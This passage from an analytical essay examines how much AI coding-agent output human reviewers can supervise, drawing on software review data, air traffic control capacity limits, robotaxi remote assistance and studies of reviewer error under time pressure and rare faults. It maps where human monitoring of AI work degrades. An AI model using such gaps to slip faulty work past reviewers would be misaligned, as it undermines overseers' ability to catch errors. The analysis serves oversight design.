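Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, found a larger effect. Review time rose by 91% in teams with faster, AI-assisted output, according to LeadDev's *The rise of coding with parallel agents* (2025). Faros AI has an interest in showing firms that they have bottlenecks to measure, and its data predates most of the growth in background agents.

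Even taken at face value, a 91% longer review time could come from a modest rise in work for reviewers who already had little time to spare. In the waiting formula, when a reviewer goes from 80% busy to just under 90% busy, each item takes 91% longer to complete, although the load has grown by only about an eighth. Faros AI also pointed to fragile tests and slow release systems, so review wasn't the only thing slowing its customers down.

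Figures from Meta look more like a real shortage of reviewer time. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that the number of code changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, with agents accounting for more than 80% of the growth. The changes that people merged also contained 106% more significant lines. Together, the two increases mean roughly three times as much code per developer. If reading time grows with length, V × L has roughly tripled too. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours has been falling, and some large groups have thousands of reviews pending.

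Houck also notes that developers in earlier research said they would ideally spend about 7% of their time on code review. In a 40-hour week that is 2.8 hours, enough for eight 20-minute reviews. A team can therefore have a serious review backlog while its members spend more than 90% of the week on other things. The reviewer time in Naito's condition is the time that people and their managers set aside for review, so it is partly a matter of choice.

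In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45% named review capacity as the single biggest bottleneck in delivering software (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). The survey's sponsor sells an AI code reviewer, so it has a commercial interest in that result. Only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, so some are presumably approving code they don't fully understand.

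AI reviewers are the natural response, and 47% in that survey said their organisations had agents review code that those same agents had written. It is unclear whether AI review shortens the queue. *Level Up!* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found that those who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests. Teams with the worst backlogs may be the quickest to adopt AI review, which would hide any benefit. Even so, the result shows that AI review does not reliably eliminate the problem.

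### When review isn't the limit

Review is one of several steps between writing code and having people use it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that large gains in coding shrank at each later stage. The paper used data on more than 500,000 developers, and Pipeline Mag gives its figures for autonomous agents: 240% more commits (saved sets of edits), 80% more projects and 30% more releases.

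Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which means that neither can easily replace the other. In a standard production formula that gives the two equal weight, unlimited AI work with the same human effort would raise output by only 26%. Amdahl's law is similar but allows no substitution.

However, the results from Demirer and colleagues don't show that review in particular is the bottleneck. On four app marketplaces, they found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. Faster review would not increase total use, because people have limited time for apps and had not asked for most of the new ones.

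On some teams, finished changes wait for computers to test them rather than for people to review them. In *AI has moved the bottlenecks in software development*, the open-source maintainer who blogs as jeremydmiller (2026) calls automated test runs the ultimate bottleneck. AI tools had helped to expand the tests to 46 separate checks per change in one project and 32 in another, but GitHub limited how many could run at once.

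Anthropic reached the same point on a much larger scale. In an engineering post, it reports merging about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day as of September (Anthropic, 2026). It says that source control (the system that stores every version of the code), builds and automated tests have replaced coding as the bottleneck. Seven people built a new source control system to handle the volume.

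The higher figure seems to be a peak. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) describes the company's chart as showing about 17,000 merges a day in early September and 30,401 on September 9. Even the lower number is nearly seven times the May average, so merges were doubling about every six weeks. At that pace, doubling the number of reviewers would have offset about six weeks of growth.

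People can't have reviewed all these changes as thoroughly as before. At 20 minutes each, 17,000 changes a day would take about 5,700 hours to review. Anthropic had just over 3,500 employees, so each of them, including non-engineers, would have had to spend a fifth of an eight-hour day reviewing code. For 30,000 changes, it would have been more than a third. Many changes are surely small, but the number merged grew far faster than the number of people who could read them.

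Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, writes that the team that builds Claude Code has moved most of the reading to machines. The goal is for most pull requests to involve at most one person, who may be the author. A classifier uses a change's risk to determine whether it needs zero, one or two human approvals, though some parts of the program always need a human reviewer. The team looks for the smallest amount of human review that doesn't lead to more reversals or incidents.

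Anthropic therefore removed the review constraint by asking people to review less. Between June and September, the Claude Code team more than doubled its merged pull requests, while the share it later had to reverse fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, because we would expect that share to rise if the team had simply stopped checking the code. Still, with twice as many changes and three-fifths the rate of reversal, the number of reversed changes would be about 20% higher. The reversals also include only faults that someone noticed, and people now read much less of the code.

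## How do air traffic control and remote vehicle operations set limits?

Software teams mostly find out how much their reviewers can handle after the review queue has grown. Air traffic authorities decide in advance how much traffic a controller can handle, and they delay aircraft that would exceed that limit. Companies that run driverless cars also have to decide how many people to keep on duty, but they have far fewer rules to follow.

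### Sectors and their capacity

Authorities divide the airspace into blocks called sectors. One controller, or a small team, keeps the aircraft in a sector safely apart and hands each one over to the next sector as it leaves. *Pessimistic Sector Capacity Estimation* (Flynn, Benkouar and Christien, 2003) defines a sector's capacity as the number of flights its controllers can safely handle in a given time without becoming overloaded. The airspace usually has room for more aircraft, but as Hanson, Gulding and Afshar point out in *Analyzing the Operational Capacity Effects of the Monitor Alert Paramater (MAP)*, the limit is normally how many the controllers can safely manage.

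According to IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, deciding how much work is too much requires agreeing on what counts as workload, how to measure it and what level is acceptable. The United States long measured it by counting aircraft, while Europe counts minutes of work.

### The American count

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives each sector a Monitor Alert Parameter (MAP). Traffic managers see a yellow alert if the forecast number of aircraft in the sector comes close to the MAP, and a red alert if it exceeds the MAP. The MAP is a signal to look more closely, so a sector may exceed it for a while.

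For more than two decades, the FAA calculated the MAP from the average time that aircraft spent in the sector. It assumed that each aircraft needs 36 seconds, or 0.6 minutes, of a controller's time:

MAP = average minutes in the sector / 0.6

If aircraft take 6 minutes to cross, each one needs a tenth of the controller's time, so the MAP is 10. This is the fan-out formula again, with 36 seconds as the interaction time. The table in the FAA's *Facility Operation and Administration* (2014) runs from 5 aircraft for a 3-minute crossing to 18 for 11 minutes or more. The MAP stops at 18, presumably because the FAA thought a controller could not handle more aircraft, however long they stayed.

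Taken literally, the formula leaves the controller no spare time, because ten aircraft at 36 seconds each fill all 6 minutes. A controller may cope with that during a short peak. Under the 2014 order, traffic managers were to act mainly when a sector would stay at or above its MAP for a sustained period, usually more than five minutes.

Hanson and colleagues recalculated the MAP for sectors run by the Miami control centre, using flights from one week in October 2015, and compared the results with the centre's published numbers. The last column below, derived from their figures, shows how much of the controller's time each aircraft could have if the sector held exactly the published number of aircraft.

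| Miami sector | Average flight time | MAP from the formula | Published MAP | Controller time per aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.5 minutes | 18 (26 without the cap) | 10 | 93 seconds |
| 4 | 9.9 minutes | 16.5 | 14 | 43 seconds |
| 19 | 16.0 minutes | 18 (27 without the cap) | 18 | 53 seconds |
| 43 | 24.6 minutes | 18 (41 without the cap) | 19 | 78 seconds |
| 46 | 6.3 minutes | 10.6 | 15 | 25 seconds |

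Miami had cut the number for Sector 3 almost in half and raised Sector 46's by about 40%. Flights through Sector 46 were short but similar, while in Sector 3 some aircraft left within 3 minutes and others stayed for almost half an hour. Hanson and colleagues had no record of the centre's reasons, but they think staff had learned from experience which sectors were harder to work and corrected the numbers accordingly. The 2014 order allowed corrections of up to three aircraft either way. Larger ones needed the agreement of both the traffic managers and representatives of the area concerned.

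The average flight time also varied. In Sector 3 it was 11 minutes in February, which would have given 19 aircraft under the uncapped formula, and 15.5 minutes in July, which would have given 26.

The FAA dropped the formula soon afterwards. The FAA's *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* (2018) explains that flight time did not reflect how complex the traffic was or how much work a particular sector involved. A workload model now supplies the baseline number. The current rule, the FAA's *Section 9. Monitor Alert Parameter*, also lets control centres adjust that number for storms, turbulence or broken navigation equipment.

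### Forty-two minutes in an hour

EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, bases its limit on controllers' working time. Its CAPAN method simulates traffic through a sector and adds up the seconds controllers spend on tasks such as updating flight data, searching for conflicts, talking to pilots and coordinating with neighbouring sectors. According to Russo's *EUROCONTROL NM CAPAN Methodology*, a sector reaches its capacity when these tasks take up 70% of a controller's time, or 42 minutes in an hour.

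The remaining 18 minutes cover recovery time and work that the simulation can't split into separate events, such as general monitoring of the radar screen. EUROCONTROL arrived at 70% by tuning the model against real-time simulations, and at least two working controllers from each unit help to check every study. The threshold is therefore specific to this way of measuring workload. Drone operators also performed worse above 70%, but that match doesn't make it a general limit on attention.

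Flynn and colleagues give a simplified version of the calculation, with average times for standard equipment and procedures:

work in seconds = 43 × flights + 70 × crossing conflicts + 10 × conflicts on the same or opposite track + 15 × climbs and descents

A conflict is a situation in which two aircraft would come too close if the controller did nothing. With only level flights and no conflicts in a sector, a controller could handle 58 flights an hour before reaching 42 minutes of work. The number is lower in real traffic, and conflicts reduce it more than any other factor.

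### Why a plain count is misleading

As with coding sessions, the number of pairs that might conflict grows much faster than the number of aircraft. Suppose that a sector with 40 flights an hour has 8 crossing conflicts, that conflicts grow in proportion to the number of pairs, and that a quarter of flights climb or descend. With the times from Flynn and colleagues, and no other conflicts, the controller's workload would be:

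| Flights per hour | Pairs of flights | Crossing conflicts | Climbs and descents | Minutes of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 2 | 5 | 17.9 |
| 40 | 780 | 8 | 10 | 40.5 |
| 60 | 1,770 | 18 | 15 | 67.8 |

The first 20 flights take 18 minutes of work, the next 20 take 23 and the last 20 take 27. Conflicts may grow more slowly in a real sector, because routes and altitudes keep many pairs of flights apart. But the same mechanism is why a controller who has handled 30 flights comfortably can't assume that 60 will be only twice the work.

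Very different numbers of aircraft can create the same amount of work, even in the same sector. In simulations of one upper-airspace sector controlled from Maastricht, Flynn and colleagues found that anywhere from 29 to 51 flights could produce a workload of 50% to 55%.

They concluded that a capacity based on average traffic is too high, because controllers are responsible for safety and have to expect the harder cases. They therefore discarded the easier situations from the simulation before calculating the limit. For that sector, this lowered the capacity from 51 flights an hour to 47, or to 42 in a stricter version.

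Researchers at NASA had already proposed a measure that would reflect complexity directly. Laudeman, Shelden and colleagues (1998), in *Dynamic Density*, combined the number of aircraft with a weighted sum of things that make traffic harder to control, such as changes of heading, speed and altitude and aircraft flying close together:

dynamic density = number of aircraft + (weight × amount) for each source of complexity

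The hard part is choosing the weights. Laudeman and colleagues tried equal weights, weights based on judgement, and weights fitted statistically to controllers' activity. The fitted weights predicted that activity best. If this holds for other work, supervisors of agents may be poor judges of which features of a task take most of their attention, and a team would learn more by timing supervisors than by asking them.

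A complexity measure must also be predictable early enough to be useful. Masalonis, Callaham and Wanke of the MITRE Corporation, a research organisation, selected 12 measures partly by how well traffic managers could forecast them up to two hours ahead. The angle at which two aircraft will cross may matter a great deal to the controller, but a manager can't use it to prevent an overload if it is known only ten minutes beforehand.

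### Errors on quiet shifts

Capacity limits protect against overload, but controllers also make mistakes when they have little to do. In *Ergonomics in air traffic control* (1990), Stager and Hameluck reviewed Canadian reports of control errors and found that most occurred at low or moderate workload.

This finding shows that a ceiling on traffic would not prevent most of the errors. It doesn't mean that quiet periods are more dangerous, because controllers spend most of their time in them. Suppose 80% of working hours are quiet or moderate and 65% of errors happen then. The busy 20% of hours would have 35% of the errors, so an error would still be about twice as likely in a busy hour.

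The collision over Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002 is the best-known example. Late that night, a single controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while a colleague rested. Traffic was light, but a delayed flight needed help to land at a nearby airport, and the main telephone lines were down for maintenance. While the controller dealt with that flight, a passenger jet and a cargo plane approached each other at the same altitude on the other screen. The controller noticed less than a minute before they collided. All 71 people on board died.

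No limit on the number of aircraft would have prevented this. The controller's average workload was low, but two tasks on different screens needed attention at the same moment. The same can happen to a developer with three coding sessions.

### What happens at the limit

Traffic managers try to prevent overloads. The current FAA rule recommends that they look 1.5 to 2.5 hours ahead, and the 2014 order advised them to act about an hour before the expected peak.

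Hanson and colleagues describe how managers usually respond to a high load. They may accept it for a short time, split the sector in two or assign another controller to it. If that isn't enough, they can reduce the traffic reaching the sector by increasing the spacing between incoming aircraft, sending some around it, keeping some circling elsewhere or delaying some on the ground before departure. Holding an aircraft at its gate inconveniences passengers but takes none of the busy controller's attention.

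Splitting a sector between two controllers may not add capacity if flights have to pass through both halves. Under the old formula, a sector that takes 10 minutes to cross has a MAP of 17. If managers cut it across the route, each half takes 5 minutes to cross and has a MAP of 8. The two controllers together could then handle only 16 aircraft, because each has to spend 36 seconds on every flight. If managers divide the sector by altitude instead, and flights stay in one layer, each controller has a MAP of 17 and capacity doubles.

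The formula exaggerates the problem, since a controller with a smaller area may need less time per aircraft. Still, a second person helps most when the two can divide the flights between them. Similarly, two people who share a group of AI agents should save much more time if each takes half of the tasks than if both have to understand every task.

The FAA also requires control centres to keep a log of red alerts for 45 days, with the expected impact and any action to be taken. If the same sector overloads at the same time every day, the centre has to analyse why and may need to redesign the sector. The centre reports problems it can't solve to a regional office, which has 60 days from receiving the report to send on a draft plan.

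### When there are too few controllers

Because of these limits, a shortage of controllers causes visible delays. EUROCONTROL's *Performance Review Report 2024* puts delays related to air traffic management at 2.13 minutes per flight in 2024, the worst level for decades. They cost airspace users about €2.8 billion, far more than the savings from pressure to lower unit costs. Air navigation providers' capacity plans had fallen short of the required level of service since 2014.

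The delay figure doesn't show how much of this was due to staffing, because other things also restrict capacity. The review body therefore welcomed a new delay code for cases where more controllers could have provided more capacity. Until airports and airlines have a few years of data under that code, the evidence supports claims about overall capacity better than claims about staff numbers.

In the United States, the FAA responded to a sudden shortage of controllers in the same way, by reducing traffic to match the number available. During the government shutdown of November 2025, when controllers were working without pay, it ordered airlines to cut flights at 40 busy airports, starting with a 4% reduction.

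Air traffic control can't hide a staff shortage as easily as a software team, which can review each change less carefully. But long shifts and combined workstations can make up for part of the shortage, as they did in Zurich.

### Remote help for driverless cars

Driverless-car companies publish much less about their limits. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven of them how they use remote staff. According to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, all seven refused to disclose how often their staff help the cars, and no federal standards govern the work.

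Only Waymo, which runs the largest US robotaxi service, has given the figures needed to calculate a ratio of cars to remote assistants. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars.

Assistants answer individual questions from the cars rather than each watching 43 of them. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, a car sends a question when it meets something ambiguous, and software assigns the question to an available person with the right training. The assistant may check whether someone has left the car or suggest a path around an obstacle. The exchange typically lasts seconds, and the assistant then returns to a shared pool. The car continues to drive itself, can reject the advice, and often resolves its question before anyone answers. A specialised team in the United States handles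 collisions, the police and towing.

Cars wait much less when assistants share all requests. Suppose a request takes 30 seconds on average and requests keep the assistants busy 80% of the time. If each assistant had their own group of cars, a car would wait two minutes on average for its turn. If any of 70 assistants could answer any request, the average wait would be well under a second, because somebody would nearly always be free.

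The pool works because an assistant can understand most requests from what the car shows them. Someone who took over a stranger's coding session would first have to find out what the task was and what its owner had already decided. Teams could share simple approvals this way, but design questions would be much harder to share.

The pool also depends on requests arriving independently. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and many Waymo cars asked for confirmation before crossing the dark junctions. Waymo acknowledged that the surge had created a backlog and slowed its responses. Coding agents could also all need help at once, for example if a shared test system fails.

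Outsiders also cannot tell from the ratio of 43 cars per person how much the cars depend on people. Waymo's cars drive about four million miles a week, or roughly 340 miles for each hour that an assistant is on duty. If requests take 30 seconds and assistants work up to the European limit of 42 minutes an hour, they could answer one request for every four miles driven. With the same ratio, they might instead answer only five requests an hour, or one every 68 miles.

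The fleet has grown since Waymo gave these figures. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) puts it at about 4,000 cars in October and reports a plan to expand it fivefold. At the February ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 470 assistants on duty. If Waymo kept the same 70, each would cover about 286 cars. Waymo told Markey that requests per mile have fallen over time and that it will adjust its staffing, so the number of cars per assistant will probably rise, but the company hasn't said how far.

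Other companies give remote staff different powers. Tesla's staff can steer a car themselves as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that staff at Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, can only give advice. If nobody answers a request from a truck, the truck is supposed to reach safety by itself, for example by pulling off the motorway.

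Zoox, the robotaxi company owned by Amazon, comes closest to air traffic practice. It monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, calls in more people, moves requests to another centre or reduces demand for help by making fewer robotaxis available. Its letter doesn't give the workload at which it takes these steps.

Working hours vary too. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while those at May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, work 7 hours and 45 minutes and get a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. There is no common rule on hours, so each company decides how long a person can do this job well.

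Quick answers can also be wrong. A federal investigation cited in Markey's report found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The car could have rejected the advice but didn't. A company that measured only response times would have counted this as a success. Waymo measures correctness as well as handling time, but it hasn't published the results.

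US rules for small drones start from a much stricter limit of one drone per remote pilot at a time, under section 107.35 of the federal aviation regulations. The FAA can waive this limit if the operator shows that the proposed flights will be safe, so the number permitted depends on the operation. Robotaxi companies face no equivalent federal limit on how many cars one remote assistant may serve.

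### What carries over to AI agents

A software team could copy the European method by timing its own work. Suppose reviewing a finished change takes 14 minutes, answering a question takes 2 and reconciling two overlapping changes takes 4. An hour with two reviews, five questions and one overlap would then include 42 minutes of work, leaving 18 to watch the other sessions and recover. These times are invented, so a team would have to measure its own and test whether 42 minutes is a suitable limit. Unlike a count of agents, this total would reflect how demanding each session is.

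People who set limits for supervising AI agents could also copy the practice of basing them on difficult hours. If a developer can properly supervise five agents on an average day but only three when the agents' changes conflict, a limit of three keeps the supervision adequate, even though the developer could handle more most of the time.

Separate authority over incoming work is harder to copy when supervising AI agents. In air traffic control, a separate unit watches the traffic forecast and can delay flights, so an overloaded controller doesn't have to decide alone whether to admit that the traffic is too heavy. A developer usually starts the agents, reviews their work and is responsible for the team's output. The developer can stop opening new sessions at any time, but also has good reason to open more.

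A limit on agents should in one respect be easier to enforce than a limit on aircraft, because most coding agents can pause for hours without harm. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so traffic managers must act long before it reaches a crowded sector, using forecasts that may be wrong. A supervisor of agents can usually wait until the queue has grown. The exception is an agent already changing a live system, since stopping halfway may be worse than continuing.

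Controllers also know what they have to prevent. In high-altitude airspace under radar control, aircraft must usually stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. A computer can detect a breach, and an authority can count breaches and lower a sector's capacity if there are too many. A team supervising AI agents has no comparable measure for a change that passes its tests but solves the wrong problem, so it may not know how many faults its reviewers miss, even if it times them as precisely as EUROCONTROL times controllers.

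Finally, controllers hold licences, train for particular sectors and work in shifts, handing over to a colleague at the end. Most people who supervise agents have none of these arrangements. The number of aircraft that a rested controller can safely handle in a familiar sector is a poor guide to how many agents a developer can supervise after answering them since the morning, in a part of the program they have never worked on.

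## How do time pressure and volume affect reviewers' decisions?

Reviewers who can't keep up with the queue can shorten each check. That might lead them to make more mistakes of every kind, or mainly to approve too much or reject too much. Little research measures this for people who review agents' work. The best evidence comes from occupations in which people have judged long queues of cases for decades, such as patent examination, radiology and airport security.

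### Less time, less evidence

People who decide faster make more errors because they have gathered less evidence, a pattern psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. Time pressure also changes which errors they make, since people with little evidence rely more on what they already expected.

Suppose one in ten of an agent's changes contains a serious fault. Before the review, the odds of a fault are 1 to 9. The reviewer looks for warning signs, such as a missing check on what a user types in, and each sign is three times as common in faulty changes as in sound ones. If the signs occur independently, each one triples the odds:

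odds of a fault after k warning signs = (1/9) × 3ᵏ

Time pressure can lead reviewers to approve changes they would otherwise send back, even if their standard stays the same. Suppose a change has three signs of a fault, and finding one puts the probability of a fault at 25%, two at 50% and three at 75%. A reviewer who sends back only changes that are more likely faulty than not must find all three. They may do that if they have ten minutes, but with two minutes they may find only one and approve the change.

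Time pressure can also push reviewers towards rejecting changes. If half of the agent's changes were faulty, a single sign of a fault would be enough for a reviewer to send a change back. A hurried reviewer would then return many sound changes that a longer look would have cleared.

*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar prediction from the economic theory of rational inattention. In this theory, information improves decisions but takes mental effort to acquire. When acquiring it becomes harder, people take in less information and rely more on their prior beliefs.

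### Patent examiners with fewer hours

Under US law, a patent examiner has to grant an application unless they can set out reasons for refusing it. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on each application, including time spent searching for earlier inventions and answering the applicant's arguments.

Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, separated the effect of time from differences between examiners. The US Patent Office expects examiners to work faster each time they rise a grade on the federal pay scale, so an examiner who rises from GS-7 to GS-14 ends up with about half as long for the same application.

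| Pay grade | Hours for an application on artificial intelligence | Hours for an application on compound tools |
|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 10.2 |

Frakes and Wasserman followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications that ended between 2002 and 2012. They compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion, so an examiner's natural leniency couldn't distort the result. Supervisors assign most applications within a technical field at random, so promoted examiners shouldn't have received easier cases. Frakes and Wasserman also checked whether applicants had already filed in Europe and Japan, which an examiner can't influence, and found no meaningful change with promotion.

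Examiners' grant rate was 18.6 percentage points higher at GS-14 than it had been at GS-7. After the researchers adjusted for years of experience, the difference was 10.3 points. Across the whole period, the office granted 68% of applications.

The examiners also searched less. Of the earlier work cited in a patent, the share found by the examiner rather than the applicant fell by 5 percentage points between the two grades, or 2 points after adjusting for experience. Examiners also relied less on the objection that an invention was obvious, which takes the most time because they have to piece together several earlier sources. Its share of all objections fell by about 5 points, from an average of 45%, while the other kinds of objection didn't decline.

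Hurried examiners therefore gave up the slowest part of the check first. If code reviewers do the same, they will still catch badly named variables and missing tests but stop working out how a change affects the rest of the program.

The extra patents also appear to be weaker than the others. Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied to the European and Japanese patent offices, which use similar standards but spend more on each application. The patents that examiners granted at GS-14 were 7 percentage points less likely to be approved by both offices than those they had granted at GS-7.

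A 7-point drop in the average implies that the extra patents were much weaker. Suppose an examiner with more time per application grants 55 of every 100, and half of those (27.5) also succeed abroad. With less time, the examiner grants 65, and 43% of those (about 28) succeed abroad. Almost none of the ten extra patents would then have passed the foreign offices. If the drop were at the low end of the statistical margin, about three of the ten would have. The starting figures are invented, but the extra patents would also look much weaker with similar ones.

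One rival explanation is that promoted examiners are less careful because fewer people check their work. Examiners do gain authority to sign off decisions themselves in the last two promotions, but they also granted more after earlier promotions, when formal supervision stayed the same. Grant rates jumped at each promotion and eventually declined while examiners remained at the same grade. After nine years at GS-14, grant rates were more than 5 percentage points lower than at the start of that grade. This pattern fits examiners gradually learning to work within a shorter time limit better than it fits examiners becoming careless. This is a strong natural experiment, but promotions were not assigned at random, and supervisors may still have relaxed their checks informally.

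Frakes and Wasserman estimate that giving every patent examiner as much time per application as a GS-7 examiner gets would lower the grant rate by about 14 percentage points, or 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year. The patent office would then have to hire more examiners or let applications wait longer. One junior examiner, quoted in a 2010 consultants' report, described the existing pressure as "essentially fighting for my life".

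Naito generalises from this study to the review of AI output and expects reviewers under pressure to become more lenient and less reliable. The evidence for lower reliability applies more widely than the evidence for leniency, because patent examiners lean towards granting partly because the law requires reasons for refusing a patent but not for granting one. Other reviewers work under different rules.

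### Busy shifts in radiology

The evidence on radiologists' workload is correlational, which makes it weaker than the patent evidence. In *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate at a Large Academic Medical Center*, Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024) counted errors made between 2014 and 2020 by specialists who read brain and spine scans, and found 643, or 2.36 per 1,000 scans.

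The rate was 1.34 per 1,000 on shifts with 19 scans or fewer and 2.60, almost twice as high, on shifts with 29 or more. It was highest, at 3.03, on shifts with 67 to 90 scans. Above 90 it fell to 2.07, but few shifts were that busy. The researchers concluded that a specialist should read no more than 19 to 26 scans in a shift.

The data give that recommendation only limited support. The hospital's records contained only a fraction of all errors, because staff found them by rechecking a few randomly chosen scans and by reviewing reports that someone had later amended. Shifts lasted between 6 and 12 hours, and the analysis didn't adjust for their length, so some shifts may have been busy only because they were long. There could also be a bias in the other direction, because busy shifts may include more simple scans. If so, the same radiologists would have done even worse with an ordinary mix.

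An earlier comparison shows how misleading such correlations can be. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Assesses Contributing Factors to Diagnostic Errors in Neuroradiology* describes a comparison of 564 scans that contained errors with a control group. Errors were more common on busier shifts, but also when the radiologist had spent longer on the scan. Difficult scans probably take longer and are easier to get wrong, so reading slowly is unlikely to be the cause of the errors. A software team could similarly find that the changes it reviewed most carefully caused the most trouble, and wrongly conclude that long reviews are useless.

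Even a small increase in the error rate adds up when reviewers work faster, because they also handle more cases. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites an estimate that radiologists who read twice as fast run a 25% higher risk of overlooking something. A radiologist who overlooks a problem in 4 scans out of 100 would then overlook one in 5 out of 100. But they would also read 200 scans in the time that 100 used to take, so they would overlook 10 problems instead of 4. The estimate is second-hand, and the source gives no details of how it was reached.

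### Long watches

A high volume of work can also affect reviewers by making them look for longer. People get worse at detecting rare events as they keep watching for them, which is called the vigilance decrement. During the Second World War, radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then asked Royal Air Force observers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. They did worse after half an hour.

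This research shaped rules on work breaks. Airport baggage screeners take a break every 20 to 30 minutes, and people who check cervical screening samples take one every 10 to 15. But most of the studies behind the rules took place in laboratories, where missing something put nobody's life at risk. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) found more than 600 studies of the effect and only four of people doing their actual jobs.

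Taylor-Phillips and colleagues did a much larger study of 360 experts who read the mammograms of 1.07 million women in England. The researchers tracked the experts' decisions as they read more sets of images without a break of at least 20 minutes.

| Position since the last break | Women called back for more tests | Average reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100th | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
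| 200th | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

As the experts worked through a batch, they sped up and raised fewer false alarms, with no statistically reliable change in the share of cancers they found. Differences between earlier and later cases can't easily explain this, because in one part of the trial that supplied the data, two experts read the same batch in opposite orders, and both became faster and called fewer women back as they went on.

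The study found no clear drop in cancer detection over long sessions, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. The odds of finding a cancer changed by an estimated factor of 0.998 for every five additional women, with a margin of error from 0.994 to 1.0008. Compounded over 200 women, that range runs from a fall in the odds of about a fifth to a rise of 3%. In a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, the number of cancers radiologists detected did fall, by 5% over the first 100 cases in a session, while their false alarms fell by 19%.

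Both results fit an expert who gradually becomes less willing to call women back. Whether the expert then misses more cancers depends on how readily they called women back at the start. English experts may have been calling back so many women that a stricter standard removed almost only false alarms.

Mackworth's observers may have declined so much more than experts reading mammograms because they couldn't control the pace. The clock hand moved whether or not they were paying attention, and they couldn't go back to check. Experts reading mammograms move on when they are ready. In a study of baggage screening, people who could work for up to an hour and choose their own breaks detected as many simulated threats as colleagues who stopped after 20 minutes.

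Supervising agents includes both kinds of work. A developer reviewing a finished change can slow down, reread it or take a break, as a mammogram reader can. A developer watching a live agent for problems is closer to Mackworth's observers, because the agent keeps working at its own speed. Long sessions are therefore likely to harm live monitoring more than reviewing finished work.

### Rare faults

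People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first drew psychologists' attention to it with an experiment in which people searched displays for a target. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

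In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested the effect in a hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1% of cases had cancer. None of the radiologists reported noticing. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in one sitting of about three hours, knowing it was a study.

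The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in their daily work and 12% of the same cancers in the study session. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed, so a careful look could have caught many of them. False alarms were somewhat less common in daily work (20%) than in the study session (27%), though the difference may be due to chance.

The two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer, since one was a clinic and the other an experiment. But radiologists should be at least as motivated with real patients, so it's hard to see why the clinical setting alone would produce more misses. The same pattern appears in laboratories, where researchers can change the frequency and nothing else.

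People demand more evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that this shift was large, about 1.8 standard deviations. People's ability to tell targets from other objects didn't reliably change. The true shift is probably smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

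When threats are rare, people searching baggage X-rays also look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats in X-Ray Baggage*.

The warning-sign example shows why this can be reasonable. If one change in a hundred is faulty instead of one in ten, the odds of a fault start at 1 to 99. Three warning signs then raise the probability of a fault to only 21%, and the reviewer needs five before a fault is more likely than not. A reviewer who knows the agent's exact error rate will therefore let through a larger share of its faults when faults are rarer. This differs from over-trust in automation, in which people check less than the error rate warrants. But if a missed fault would do serious harm, the reviewer should send changes back at a much lower probability than 50%, and the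 prevalence effect makes them less likely to do so.

As agents improve, reviewers miss a larger share of the faults. For example, if a team's agents deliver 1,000 changes and 10% are faulty, reviewers might miss 12% of the faults. If better agents cut the faulty share to 1%, reviewers might miss 30%. These miss rates come from the mammogram study and are only illustrative.

| Agents | Changes | Faults | Faults missed |
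|---|---|---|---|
| Old agents | 1,000 | 100 | 12 |
| New agents, same output | 1,000 | 10 | 3 |
| New agents, ten times the output | 10,000 | 100 | 30 |

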